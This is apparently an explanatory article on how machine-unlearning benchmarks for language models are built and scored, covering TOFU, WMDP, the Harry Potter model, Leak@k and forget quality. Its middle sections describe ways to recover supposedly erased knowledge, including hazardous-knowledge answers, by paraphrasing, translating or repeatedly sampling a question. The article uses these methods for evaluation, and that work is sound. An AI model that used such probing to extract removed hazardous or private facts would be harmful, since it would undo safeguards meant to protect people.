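# Building benchmarks for machine unlearning: test questions, control tasks and the reporting of results

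## What an unlearning benchmark contains

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain data or knowledge. Cao and Yang coined the term in 2015 (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026, *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*). Research now centres on large language models (LLMs), which produce text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) after another. An unlearning benchmark is a standard set of models, data, test questions and scores that researchers use to check whether an unlearning method removed what it should and left the rest intact.

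Privacy was the first reason to want unlearning. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and California's Delete Act require companies to erase personal data on request, as Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *K-Bench*, and a request can arrive after a company has trained a model on the data. Copyright is another reason. Several newspapers have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of their articles, as Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) mention in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*. A third reason is hazardous knowledge. A model that has learned enough virology or hacking technique might help someone do harm, and its developer may want to remove that ability even though nobody has asked to have a particular record deleted.

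The surest way to remove data from a model is to delete the data and train the model again from the beginning, but for a large model this costs too much to do whenever someone wants, say, an address removed. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs behind released models such as GPT-4.5. Using Epoch AI's database up to July 2026, Poleg finds in *The price of the frontier* that the cost of the most expensive single run has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023.

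One way to reduce the compute needed for retraining, SISA, splits the training data into shards and trains a separate model on each, so that a deletion affects only one shard. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, consider it rarely practical for LLMs because it needs a special training pipeline and much more storage. SISA also doesn't help with a model already trained the ordinary way.

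### One invented fact, three models

The target model is the model before unlearning. It has learned the forget set, which is the data it should lose. An unlearning method turns it into the unlearned model. The retain model, trained only on the remaining data (the retain set), is the reference for what perfect unlearning would look like.

Suppose the training data included the sentence "The botanist Tilda Marrow was born in Bergen." Marrow is fictional, so a model could have learned her birthplace only from this sentence. The models should answer as follows.

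| Question | Target model | Retain model | Unlearned model, if the method worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where was Tilda Marrow born? | Bergen | A guess, such as London | A guess of the same kind |
| What did the botanist Tilda Marrow study? | Plants | Plants | Plants |
| In which Norwegian city is the Bryggen wharf? | Bergen | Bergen | Bergen |

The retain model has read nothing about Marrow, yet it answers the question about plants correctly because the question contains the word "botanist". An unlearned model that got this question wrong would have lost too much. Triantafillou and colleagues explain that unlearning in the classical sense removes only the knowledge added by training on the forget set. For a single example, they define the size of that addition as the chance that a model trained with the example answers it correctly, minus the chance that a model trained without it does. If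 those chances were 95% and 90%, an unlearning method should lower accuracy by five percentage points rather than to zero.

A model that replies "I can't help with that" to every question about Marrow no longer reveals her birthplace, but it does not behave like the retain model and may still contain the fact. Yu and colleagues object that a benchmark checking only one answer to one question cannot distinguish such a model from one that has lost the information. However, it is not obvious that a confident wrong guess serves Marrow better than a refusal, and Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) leave that question open in *Position*.

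The formal definition is stricter than any table of answers. Training involves chance (the starting weights, the order of the data), so the same data give a slightly different model each time, and the definition therefore compares probability distributions over models. Write D for all the training data, F for the forget set, A for the training procedure and U for the unlearning procedure. Then U achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set R of possible models,

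Pr[A(D without F) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), F, D) ∈ R] + δ,

and the same holds with the two probabilities swapped. With ε and δ both at zero, unlearning and retraining produce exactly the same distribution. Checking this directly would take many retrained models. For LLMs even one is usually out of reach, because of the cost and because outsiders seldom have the training data. So benchmark builders ask the unlearned model questions instead.

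### The four components

Thaker and colleagues divide an LLM unlearning benchmark into four components: a base model, optionally with task data to train it on first; forget and retain data for the unlearning method to use; test questions; and metrics.

The task data are optional but important. A builder who invents facts must first fine-tune the base model on them (that is, train it a little further), or the model would have nothing to forget. Fine-tuning takes little compute, so the builder can repeat it without the forget set and obtain a real retain model, which is why Thaker and colleagues recommend the arrangement. A builder who uses real knowledge can skip the fine-tuning but has to show that the model knew the facts to begin with, because otherwise a method could get credit for removing knowledge the model never had.

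It is also hard to separate the real knowledge a model should forget from what it should keep. If a model should forget the Harry Potter novels, for example, it is unclear whether it should also forget what fan sites and reviews say about them. In *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) describe this as the main drawback of real-world material, which has the advantage of richer content and connections. Of four well-known benchmarks in a table in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), only TOFU, which uses invented authors, has a forget set that is fully separate from the retain set.

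An unlearning method trains on forget data, the examples to remove, and retain data, the examples to protect. Qiu and colleagues divide the protected examples into two sets. The neighbour set holds facts that are close to the forgotten ones but should be kept, such as another botanist's birthplace when the forgotten facts are about a botanist. The "world set" holds general knowledge with no particular connection to the forgotten facts.

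Researchers use "forget set" both for these data and for the test questions about them. The double meaning reflects a real problem, which is that people develop their methods on the test questions when a benchmark has no separate data. Thaker and colleagues found that some researchers did this even with PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of safety-related questions and answers that has a separate test portion, and claimed success on the same questions they had trained on.

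### How exactly the forget set is specified

In some benchmarks, the forget set is a list of examples that the model is known to have seen in training. TOFU is built this way, and *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) uses it as its main benchmark, with a reference model trained without the forgotten authors. Anyone can check the reference model to see what the model would do if it had never seen those examples.

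Thaker and colleagues describe a looser arrangement in which the builder names specific texts that the model may or may not have been trained on. They include in this category the Harry Potter benchmark and WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) points out that the model commonly used with WMDP was never fine-tuned on the forget texts, so its knowledge of the subject comes from its general training. A model retrained without those texts might well have nearly as much of this knowledge from other sources.

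The loosest way to specify what a model should forget is to name a topic without supplying any data. RWKU, for instance, supplies the names of famous people. But "forget Stephen King" could cover his life, his novels, quotations from them or discussion of the film adaptations, as Yoon, Jun and No (2026) observe in *Position*. In practice, the test questions then determine what counts as forgetting, and a method can score well by fitting them. Thaker and colleagues add that, unless the benchmark defines what must be forgotten, nobody can say how far removing it should affect related facts. The benchmark might therefore require a combination of scores that no method could reach.

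Two of the 2026 papers make nearly the same distinction but use the word "unlearning" for opposite sides of it. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word for deleting a precisely specified set of data, judged against retraining, and would call the rest suppression, editing or alignment. Triantafillou and colleagues call that task "untraining". For them, unlearning starts from a few examples of a concept and aims at a model that never saw any example of it, including unlisted ones. If the training data contain many pictures of circles and the forget set lists two, the model would still recognise circles after perfect untraining but not after perfect unlearning.

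The choice of word seems to matter less than the choice of reference model. A model retrained without the listed records is the right comparison for a deletion request but not for hazardous knowledge, because an unlearned model could match it perfectly and still be dangerous.

### Probes, query variation and control tasks

A single test question is called a probe. Qiu and colleagues sort the usual formats into filling a gap, continuing a text, multiple choice and short answers. "Tom likes to eat" can continue with "apples" or with "at midnight", so an unexpected continuation is weak evidence that the model has forgotten what Tom eats. Multiple-choice questions have clear right answers and prevent the model from making up something irrelevant, but a model that guesses among four options gets about a quarter of them right.

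Query variation means systematically changing how a benchmark asks for the same fact, by using different wording, another format, another language or more steps of reasoning. For example, "Where was Tilda Marrow born?" can be reversed to "Which botanist called Marrow came from Bergen?" If the unlearned model fails the first question but readily accepts the link between Marrow and Bergen when the second appears among others with invented names and cities, the method has blocked one way of retrieving the fact without removing it.

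A control task is a test whose result should not change after unlearning, so a change reveals damage. General exams are the common choice, especially MMLU, which spans 57 academic subjects. Thaker and colleagues built a more sensitive control task by taking harmless exam questions and replacing one wrong option in each with "SARS-CoV-2", a term frequent in the hazardous biology texts used as forget data. The original model's accuracy generally went up, but the accuracy of two unlearned models, which had kept respectable scores on the unaltered exam, fell to near chance or below.

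A benchmark builder also has to decide where to check for leaked information. Yu and colleagues tested models as agents, which call tools and search stored documents, and checked six places where a secret might appear, including the reasoning text and the tool results. When the secret was in the model's weights, none of twenty published methods demonstrably removed it. When it was in the prompt or the document store, the agent leaked it on 22–86% of queries. Changing the weights could not have prevented those leaks, so they are less evidence against the methods than against any claim that a clean score covers a whole deployed system. The meaning of a score depends partly on the threat model, which specifies what an adversary can see and do.

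### The measures

Answer accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right. ROUGE overlap compares the model's wording with the correct answer. The common version, ROUGE-L recall, takes the longest sequence of words that both contain in the same order and divides its length by the length of the correct answer. If the correct answer is "Tilda Marrow was born in Bergen" and the model writes "Tilda Marrow was born in London", five of six words match and the score is 0.83, even though the birthplace is wrong. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) follows the usual practice of treating a lower score on the forget set as better unlearning. Yoon and colleagues disagree, and the example supports their view because a retain model would produce sentences like the one about London and score high, while a blanket refusal would score close to zero.

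Answer probability is the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, whatever it outputs. It can show that a model still gives the correct answer, "Bergen", an unusually high probability even when it outputs "London".

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given text was in the training data. *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) treats the forgotten questions as members and unseen questions in the same language as non-members, and scores each question by how well the model predicts it. The result is an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member outscores a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 means the test does no better than chance, which researchers often take as a sign of successful forgetting.

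Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, show why that reading has to be compared with a retain model's. They retrained models without the deleted records and ran the test on them. On one collection of texts the result was close to chance, as hoped. On another it was 0.122, so a target of 0.5 would have failed a model that was never trained on the deleted records. The target should therefore be the retain model's score.

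The same four measures are also used on the retain set and control tasks to assess utility, meaning how well the unlearned model still performs on everything it was not meant to forget. Unlearning should leave these scores unchanged.

### How widely researchers use this design

Thaker and colleagues reviewed the 72 papers from 2024 in a public reading list on LLM unlearning and found that 82% tested their methods with forget and retain questions. TOFU and WMDP alone appeared in 31%, and five collections of test material accounted for almost half of the papers. The reviewers judged the forget-and-retain design to be a limited measure of progress at best and misleading at worst.

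Despite the criticism, researchers still evaluate most methods with forget and retain questions, according to Lizzo and Heck. They also still rely on a few benchmarks, although more have become available. Qiu and colleagues compared 18 benchmarks in 2025 and listed 31 studies that used TOFU, 17 that used WMDP, ten for MUSE (news and books), nine for the Harry Potter benchmark and three for RWKU. For eight of the 18, they listed no later users. In September 2026, Yu and colleagues wrote that TOFU, MUSE and WMDP dominate the field, and *Forget What Comes Next*, from November, tests its method on all three. Xu and colleagues, who reviewed work up to late August 2026, found that the studies they examined most closely usually tested forgetting and utility, but few checked whether the forgotten material had returned after later changes to the model.

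## Who's Harry Potter: how other ways of asking changed the result

In *Who's Harry Potter?*, one of the earliest attempts to make a large language model forget something, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to remove the Harry Potter novels from Meta's chat model Llama-2-7B-Chat. The unlearning took about one GPU-hour (an hour of computing on one graphics processor), compared with the more than 184,000 Meta had spent training the model.

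The forget data were the text of the novels plus synthetic discussions, blog posts and encyclopedia-style entries about them, roughly three million tokens. GPT-4 listed some 1,500 expressions peculiar to the books and proposed a generic substitute for each, such as "Skyball" for "Quidditch". Eldan and Russinovich recorded how Llama continued passages containing the substitutes, then fine-tuned it to continue the original passages in the same way. They also further trained a second copy of Llama on the books and steered the first copy away from words the second had become more likely to produce. Afterwards, the first copy completed "Harry Potter's two best friends are" with "a talking cat and a dragon".

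### The original test and its controls

To measure forgetting, Eldan and Russinovich gave the model 300 prompts. Most were the beginnings of sentences for the model to complete, though Thaker and colleagues call them questions. GPT-4 wrote the prompts from random passages of the novels, with hints that ranged from obvious (the name Dumbledore) to subtle (a scar on a forehead).

GPT-4 then graded each completion. It gave a 3 for a name or detail that was unique to the books and absent from the prompt; a 2 for something only typical of the books, such as a wizard the prompt had not mentioned; a 1 for a possible lucky guess; and a 0 for no sign of familiarity. The final score ignored grades of 0 and 1 and gave a 3 five times the weight of a 2. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024), which later repeated the test, describes the result as an average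 on a scale from 0 to 1.

This score, called familiarity, fell from 0.290 to 0.007. Eldan and Russinovich found that GPT-4 graded inaccurately, so they also inspected the final model's completions by hand. A second test used 30 prompts and added up the probability that the model gave to book-specific next words, which fell from 24% to under 1%. After "Harry Potter studies", for example, the probability of "magic" fell from 22% to zero.

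The control tasks were seven general benchmarks of common sense, reading and school science, including HellaSwag and OpenBookQA. The largest loss was 2.6 percentage points, on the harder half of a science exam called ARC, and no other loss exceeded two points. But these benchmarks had little to do with fantasy or film. Lynch and colleagues later tested five subjects closer to the novels and found that the model's familiarity had dropped in four of them, including English mythology and the production of the Harry Potter films.

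Eldan and Russinovich concluded that they could "effectively erase the model's ability to generate or recall Harry Potter-related content". But they reported a few leaks. For example, the model still listed Hogwarts when asked for famous fictional schools. They also warned that their prompts might miss knowledge that other methods could bring out, and they released the model so that others could look for it.

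Later researchers had no retain model, so they could compare the unlearned model only with the original. Nobody knows what familiarity score a Llama would have received if it had been trained on text that included newspapers and film reviews but not the novels.

### Question format

A benchmark builder can ask for the same fact in other ways with little preparation. The table shows four variations of "Where was Tilda Marrow born?", a question about the fictional botanist whose birthplace a model should forget.

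| Variation | New version | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Question format | "Tilda Marrow was born in (A) Bergen (B) London" | The fact and the language |
| Paraphrase | "What is Tilda Marrow's birthplace?" | The fact, the format and the language |
| Language | "Où est née Tilda Marrow ?" | The fact and the format |
| Repeated sampling | The original question, put to the model ten times | Every word of the question |

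(Builders can also reach a fact through an alias or by linking it to a second fact, but those questions take more work to prepare.)

A change of test format overturned the verdict on the Harry Potter model. Lynch and colleagues suspected that the familiarity score unduly favored the unlearning method. A completion gets a high grade only if it contains words specific to the books, and Eldan and Russinovich had trained the model to avoid those words. A different format can show whether a method removed a fact or only discouraged one kind of output.

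Lynch and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 write 1,239 trivia questions, such as what Harry's owl is called, and used them in two formats. In the short-answer format, the model wrote a sentence and GPT-4 marked it right or wrong. In the two-option format, the model only had to reply "A" or "B", so it could answer without using any Harry Potter vocabulary.

In a rerun of the familiarity test with a version of GPT-4 Turbo as the grader, the unlearned model scored 77% lower than the original. The 2023 figures work out to a 98% drop. The unlearned model scored higher than the original on the short-answer trivia, and most of the gap between the two models disappeared on the two-option questions.

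The two-option result is weaker evidence than it looks because a model that knows nothing still gets half of such questions right, which narrows any gap in scores. Guessing is unlikely to explain the short-answer result. However, the trivia questions also covered different facts from the 300 prompts, so the content changed along with the format. To isolate the effect of format, a benchmark builder would have to turn each prompt into a question about the same fact.

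New questions can also mislead when the builder selects them by their results. For *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write short factual questions about Harry Potter and put them to the original and unlearned models. They discarded every question that both models got right or both got wrong, which left 35. On these, the overlap between the model's wording and the correct answer was 0.973 before unlearning and 0.568 after. The selection had removed every question on which the unlearned model still matched the original, so the large drop isn't evidence of much more forgetting than Lynch and colleagues found. The two scores can help to compare ways of extracting the remaining answers, but they don't measure how much of the books the model still knows.

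### Paraphrase

A paraphrase changes only the wording of a question, so it can reveal that an unlearning method's effect depends on particular words. Doshi and Stickland (2024) tested this in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* with multiple-choice questions on biology and cybersecurity, most of them from the hazardous-knowledge benchmark WMDP or the general exam MMLU. They applied two unlearning methods to two models, Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B, and then rewrote the questions in more than a dozen ways. For example, they turned the questions into poems or conversations, put filler text in front of them, translated them, and replaced technical jargon with everyday words.

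Paraphrasing alone had its clearest effect on Llama after unlearning with RMU, a method that pushes the model's internal response to the forget data towards random noise. When Doshi and Stickland removed the jargon from the cybersecurity questions and answer options, accuracy rose from 6.0% to 16.4%. Before unlearning, the model had scored 46.6% on the unaltered questions.

Both of the lower scores are below the 25% expected from guessing because the unlearned model often gave no answer. Doshi and Stickland also report its accuracy on only the questions it answered, which fell from 33.6% with the original wording to 27.4% with the new wording. Dividing the overall accuracy by this figure shows that the model answered about 18% of the original questions and about 60% of the reworded ones. So the paraphrase mostly got the model to answer more often, and its answers were not much better than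 guesses. Doshi and Stickland give no scores for the original models on the reworded questions, so we can't tell whether the plain wording made the questions easier for any model.

Other changes had larger effects. Of the twelve combinations of model, unlearning method and question set, translation raised accuracy most in five. In another five, first showing the model five solved questions from an unrelated exam subject raised it most. Paraphrasing in English was the most effective change in only one combination, and in the remaining one none of the changes helped.

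Some of these gains do suggest that knowledge survived. After unlearning with the LLMU method, Llama got 3.0% of the WMDP biology questions right in English but 37.4% in Hindi, and the Hindi score is well above chance.

### Language

Translating a question can reveal that a method blocked a fact only in the language of the forget data. The evidence for the Harry Potter model is mixed. Lynch and colleagues translated the completion prompts into Spanish and Russian, and the unlearned model still scored below the original, which they took as a sign that the forgetting had carried over to other languages. But the original model also did far worse in those languages than in English, which left less of a difference to measure.

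*Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024), by contrast, gives examples of plain questions in Russian that the unlearned model answered with correct descriptions of Harry Potter, Dumbledore and Snape. These few selected examples show that some knowledge survived, but not how much. Lynch and colleagues translated sentence openings rather than questions, so the two results need not conflict.

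A controlled test needs the same facts in every language, which some multilingual benchmarks lack. *FAME* (Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues, 2025) has 20 questions about each of 1,000 invented actors and film directors. The questions are in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, but each person exists in only one of these languages. Researchers can therefore use FAME to test whether a method works on Italian facts as well as on English ones, but not whether a fact erased in English is still available in Italian.

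Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) built the test in *Knowledge Beyond Language* for that second purpose. They invented 200 people, wrote 19 questions about each and translated all 3,800 into nine other languages. They left names unchanged so that each person would be recognisable in every language. They checked each translation by translating it back into English, and revised it until a human annotator agreed that the meaning was preserved. They used eight of the ten languages both to teach the model the facts and for unlearning. They used Afrikaans and Spanish only in the test, to show whether facts had spread to languages in which the model had never seen them.

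Their Knowledge Persistence Score takes the facts that the unlearned model gets wrong in one language and measures the share it still gets right in another. If the model fails on 100 forget-set questions in English but answers 30 of them correctly in German, the score for that pair is 0.30. The researchers then average over the other languages. Separate scores for each language would not show whether the model fails on the same facts in both. A model that fails on half of the questions in English and half in German may have lost the same half in both, or it may still be able to give each fact in one language or the other.

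The size of the effect depends on the pair of languages. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) extends TOFU, the benchmark about invented authors, to ten languages. The table shows the probability that the model assigned to the correct answers about the forgotten authors, before and after unlearning in English.

| Language of the question | Before unlearning | After unlearning in English | Retain model |
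|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| French | 0.96 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Farsi | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.10 |

After unlearning in English, the probability the model gave the correct answers in English fell below the retain model's 0.09. In French it came close to the retain model's level, but in Farsi it stayed at well over half of its original value. Unlearning in Farsi left a similar gap, with a probability of 0.56 remaining in English.

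Even the script a question is written in can change the result. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, also translated TOFU and unlearned its invented authors in English from a Llama 3 model. The model then passed TOFU's forgetting test in English, Spanish, Italian and romanized Hindi, but failed it in Hindi script. Poor translation is an unlikely explanation, because bilingual reviewers accepted 96.5% of a sample in Hindi script and 94.25% in Roman letters. The test compares the unlearned model statistically with a retain model, so a failure means that the two still differ noticeably. It does not show that anyone could get the facts from the model by asking in Hindi.

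### Repeated sampling and Leak@k

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Most unlearning benchmarks use greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step, so a question always gets the same answer. Chat products usually draw tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so the same question can get different answers.

In *The Boy Who Survived*, Shostack (2024) tried ordinary prompts on the Who's Harry Potter model. When asked whether it knew what a muggle was, the model mentioned "the harry harris series by jasper fforde". Shostack entered the question again without the final full stop, and the model attributed the word to "the Harry Potter book series by Terry Pratchett". Two of the first ten prompts produced an explicit mention of Harry Potter.

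Repeated sampling keeps every word of the question the same. It can reveal a fact that the model still gives some probability, but not enough for the fact to appear in the likeliest answer. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, turned this into a measure. For one question, let the model write k independent answers and give each a score S between 0 and 1 for how much of the forgotten fact it reveals. Leak@k is the expected score of the most revealing answer:

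Leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, S_k)].

If each answer either leaks the fact (1) or does not (0), and leaks it with probability p, this is the chance of at least one leak:

Leak@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose the model names Bergen as Tilda Marrow's birthplace in 5% of its answers. The chance that none of ten answers names Bergen is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so Leak@10 is about 40%. A test using greedy decoding would most likely record the fact as forgotten.

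A benchmark has to calculate Leak@10 for each question before averaging. If a model leaks 10% of the time on one question and never on another, the average chance of a leak per answer is again 5%, but after ten answers the average Leak@10 is only about 33%.

In practice nobody knows p, so Reisizadeh and colleagues generate 200 answers to each question. If c of n answers leak, they calculate the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain at least one leak:

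1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With 10 leaks in 200 answers, the estimate of Leak@10 is about 41%. They could also generate just ten answers and see whether any of them leaks, but that estimate would vary much more from one run to the next.

They tested several unlearning methods on TOFU with a small Llama model. A second model judged whether each answer implied the correct one. These results are for unrestricted sampling, in which the model may choose any token with its full probability.

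| Model | Leak@1 | Leak@128 |
|---|---|---|
| Target model | 0.288 | 0.886 |
| Retain model | 0.169 | 0.622 |
| Unlearned with NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 |
| Unlearned with RULE | 0.001 | 0.041 |

NPO is a widely used method that trains a model away from its original answers to the forget questions. Its score rises from 0.206 with one answer to 0.745 with 128, and Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude from results like this that almost all existing methods fail. But the retain model, which was never trained on the forgotten authors, also rises from 0.169 to 0.622, because a model will guess many of the answers in 128 attempts. The gap between NPO and the retain model grows from about 4 percentage points to about 12. This is still evidence of surviving knowledge, but the effect is much smaller than the raw scores suggest.

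The best score, near zero, came from RULE, a method that Reisizadeh and colleagues designed for this measure. RULE repeatedly samples answers during unlearning and adds the leaking ones to the forget data. The resulting model avoids the right answer far more consistently than a model that never learned it. This may suit someone who only wants the facts to stay hidden, but not someone who wants the model to behave as if it had been retrained without them.

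The sampling settings also affect the result. Reisizadeh and colleagues varied "top-p", which limits the choice at each step to the most likely tokens that together reach a given probability. With a limit of 20%, extra answers revealed little on TOFU, but with no limit, leakage rose steeply even when the other settings kept the answers fairly predictable. A Leak@k score therefore means little unless the researcher also reports the settings.

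A low score that stays flat as k grows can also come from a model that no longer answers questions properly. On WMDP's biology questions, a model unlearned with NPO stayed at 26% accuracy however many answers the researchers drew. When they added "Sorry, I don't know the answer" as a fifth option, the model chose it more than 90% of the time, and when they asked for free text, it wrote gibberish.

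### The objection that all evaluations are brittle

All language models are sensitive to wording. Reordering the options in a multiple-choice exam, or translating it, changes scores even for models that have not undergone unlearning. A different result after rewording may therefore reflect how language models behave in general more than the effects of unlearning.

Thaker and colleagues accept that the problem is general and give two replies. One is that unlearning can make a model more sensitive than it was before. For example, they made "SARS-CoV-2" a wrong option in exam questions. This change generally helped the original model but lowered accuracy across all subjects by 28% in one unlearned with RMU, a difference that ordinary brittleness would not explain.

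This reply works only for tests that compare the target model with the retain model under the same conditions. *Multilingual Amnesia* and Leak@k include this comparison. Doshi and Stickland's paraphrase tests do not, so the objection applies more strongly to their results.

The other reply is that sensitivity to wording is more serious in unlearning than in ordinary exams. When an exam score depends on the wording, users should be careful with leaderboards. But a model that reveals someone's private data under one wording out of ten has failed to protect that person's privacy, even if its other nine answers are safe.

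I think this is right for some facts and too strong for others.

A retain model gets many of TOFU's answers right within 128 attempts, and a person who doesn't already know the answer can't tell it from the wrong ones, so one correct answer is poor evidence of a leak. For a phone number or a home address, one correct answer is enough because a lucky guess is very unlikely.

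## TOFU: invented authors as a known target

Eldan and Russinovich's Harry Potter test had no retain model. A few months later, *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) made one possible by inventing the facts to be forgotten. TOFU, short for Task of Fictitious Unlearning, has 4,000 questions and answers about 200 authors who do not exist, so a model can learn the answers only if someone trains it on them.

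TOFU is meant to imitate the case of a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article and asks for an LLM to stop answering questions about them. A researcher who uses an invented person already knows which facts about them were in the model's training text, but would have to search trillions of words to find this out for a real person of this kind.

### Making the authors

GPT-4 wrote the biographies. A trial run with a simple prompt produced 50 authors who were too alike. Most were born between 1970 and 1980, very often in 1975 and especially in August. Their book titles often contained "echoes", "shadows", "tides" and "whispers", and many of the authors had a "magical" style. These patterns come from GPT-4's training, and another language model may share them. That model could then answer 1975 for a birth year and be right fairly often without having learned anything about the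 author.

Maini and colleagues therefore fixed most of the details themselves. The final procedure had five steps.

1. They chose each author's birthplace, gender, year of birth, genre and parents' occupations, and took keywords for the book titles from a catalogue of real books.
2. GPT-4 invented a name to suit the birthplace, gender and year, then wrote 20 questions about the author with detailed answers. The prompt required the author's full name in the question.
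3. They fine-tuned two base models, Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5, on all 4,000 pairs. This gave the target models.
4. They marked 2, 10 or 20 authors as the forget set, which is 1%, 5% or 10% of the data (40, 200 or 400 questions). The other authors form the retain set.
5. For each of these splits, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on the retain set alone. This gave the retain models.

To check that the target models had learned the facts, TOFU measured ROUGE-L recall, the overlap with the correct answer's wording. Recall rose from 0.36 in the base model to 0.98 in the target model for Llama, and from 0.44 to 0.87 for Phi. The base models scored well above zero even though they had not been trained on text about the invented authors, presumably because a full-sentence answer repeats much of the question.

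### Why the retain model is affordable

The invented authors did not appear in the pretraining data (the text used in the long first stage of training), so a builder has to repeat only the fine-tuning. For TOFU, that meant five passes through at most 4,000 short answers in batches of 32, or about 625 weight updates. Maini and colleagues ran all their experiments on two workstation graphics cards.

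*Forget What Comes Next* gives an example of how a retain model answers when asked about the parents of an invented author, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. The target model answers correctly that the father was a florist and the mother a game developer. The retain model, which was not trained on this author, answers just as fluently that the father was a doctor and the mother a military officer.

TOFU tests only the removal of facts that a model learned in a brief final round of training, and a method that works on those may not work on facts from pretraining. Maini and colleagues accept this limitation as part of the design. TOFU has also been public since January 2024, so a base model pretrained on web text from after that date may already have learned about the invented authors. Researchers using such a model should first test it on the questions before any fine-tuning.

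### Controls at growing distance

TOFU has three control sets, which differ in how close they are to the forgotten authors. The retain set is the closest, with questions about the other invented authors. The second set has questions about real authors, which are similar in subject to the forgotten material but were not part of the fine-tuning data. The third set, with questions about world facts, is the furthest.

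Control questions at several distances from the forgotten material are useful because unlearning tends to do more damage to closely related knowledge. Maini and colleagues tested gradient difference, which trains the model away from the answers to be forgotten while continuing to train it on retained ones. When they used it to remove ten invented authors from Llama, the ROUGE score for the other invented authors fell sharply, along with the score for the forgotten ones. The score for real authors fell less, and the score for world facts hardly moved. General-knowledge controls alone would have revealed almost none of this damage.

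The experiment also limited compute. Maini and colleagues wanted the compute used for unlearning to grow in proportion to the forget set, since a company would not want to process its whole training set for every deletion request. A method could therefore train on at most as many retained examples as forgotten ones.

### The truth ratio

To measure forgetting, Maini and colleagues compare the probability of a correct answer with the probabilities of similar wrong ones.

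GPT-4 wrote a paraphrase ã of each correct answer, together with five wrong answers that kept the same sentence pattern. They use the paraphrase because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact sentence the model was trained on. For a question q, the truth ratio is

R = [average over the five wrong answers â of P(â | q)^(1/|â|)] / P(ã | q)^(1/|ã|),

where |a| is the number of tokens in an answer. The exponent turns the probability of the whole answer into a typical probability per token, so that long answers are not at a disadvantage.

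For the invented botanist Tilda Marrow, the paraphrase might be "Tilda Marrow's birthplace is Bergen", and the wrong answers might replace Bergen with London, Oslo, Turin, Lyon and Porto. Suppose the models give these sentences the following probabilities per token.

| Model | Correct paraphrase | Average of the wrong answers | Truth ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
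| Retain model | 0.40 | 0.44 | 1.10 |
| Unlearned model | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

A low ratio means that the model favours the truth. The unlearned model has moved towards the retain model but still leans towards Bergen.

The retain model's ratio need not be exactly 1. The model is biased towards some guesses about where a Tilda Marrow might come from, and on some questions such biases will happen to favour the right answer. *KUDA* (2026) describes a ratio of about 1 as the sign of success. This is a convenient shorthand, but Maini and colleagues aim for the ratios to have the same distribution as the retain model's.

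### Forget quality

To compare the two sets of ratios, they use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, a standard statistical test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. For any value x, let F_U(x) be the share of forget-set questions on which the unlearned model's truth ratio is at most x, and let F_R(x) be the same share for the retain model. The test finds the largest difference between the two:

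D = max over x of |F_U(x) − F_R(x)|.

If 70% of the unlearned model's ratios are at most 0.6, compared with 40% of the retain model's, and this gap is no larger at any other value, then D = 0.30.

The test turns D into a p-value, roughly the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the two distributions were really the same. With n ratios from one model and m from the other, the formula in the TOFU paper works out as

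p = 2 · exp(−2 · D² · nm / (n + m)).

(This approximation holds when p is small.) Forget quality is this p-value. A high value means the test does not detect a difference between the unlearned model and the retain model. The usual threshold is 0.05.

Forget quality has an advantage over measures that count a lower score as better, because a model can also fail by forgetting too much. If a method makes the true answer abnormally unlikely, the truth ratios rise far above the retain model's, and the test detects that difference too.

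The drawback is that a p-value depends on the number of questions as well as the size of the gap. The formula gives the following results for the same gap of 0.30 on each of TOFU's three splits.

| Split | Questions | Forget quality when D = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 0.055 |
| 5% | 200 | 0.00000003 |
| 10% | 400 | about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

An unlearned model could pass on the smallest split and fail by a wide margin on the largest while being equally far from the retain model on both. The figures published by Maini and colleagues show the same effect. Comparing the target Llama, before any unlearning, with the retain models gave a p-value of 0.0005 on the 1% split and about 10⁻¹⁹ on the 10% split. Solving the formula for D gives gaps of roughly 0.45 and 0.33, so the split with the larger gap has the higher p-value. Forget quality can rank methods on one split, but its values can't be compared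 across splits. Reporting D as well gives readers a better idea of how much knowledge remains.

### Checking the test on models with known histories

Maini and colleagues tried the test on pairs of models whose training they knew. As expected, any two retain models looked alike on authors that neither had seen, with p-values between 0.77 and 0.99, and the target model differed from every retain model.

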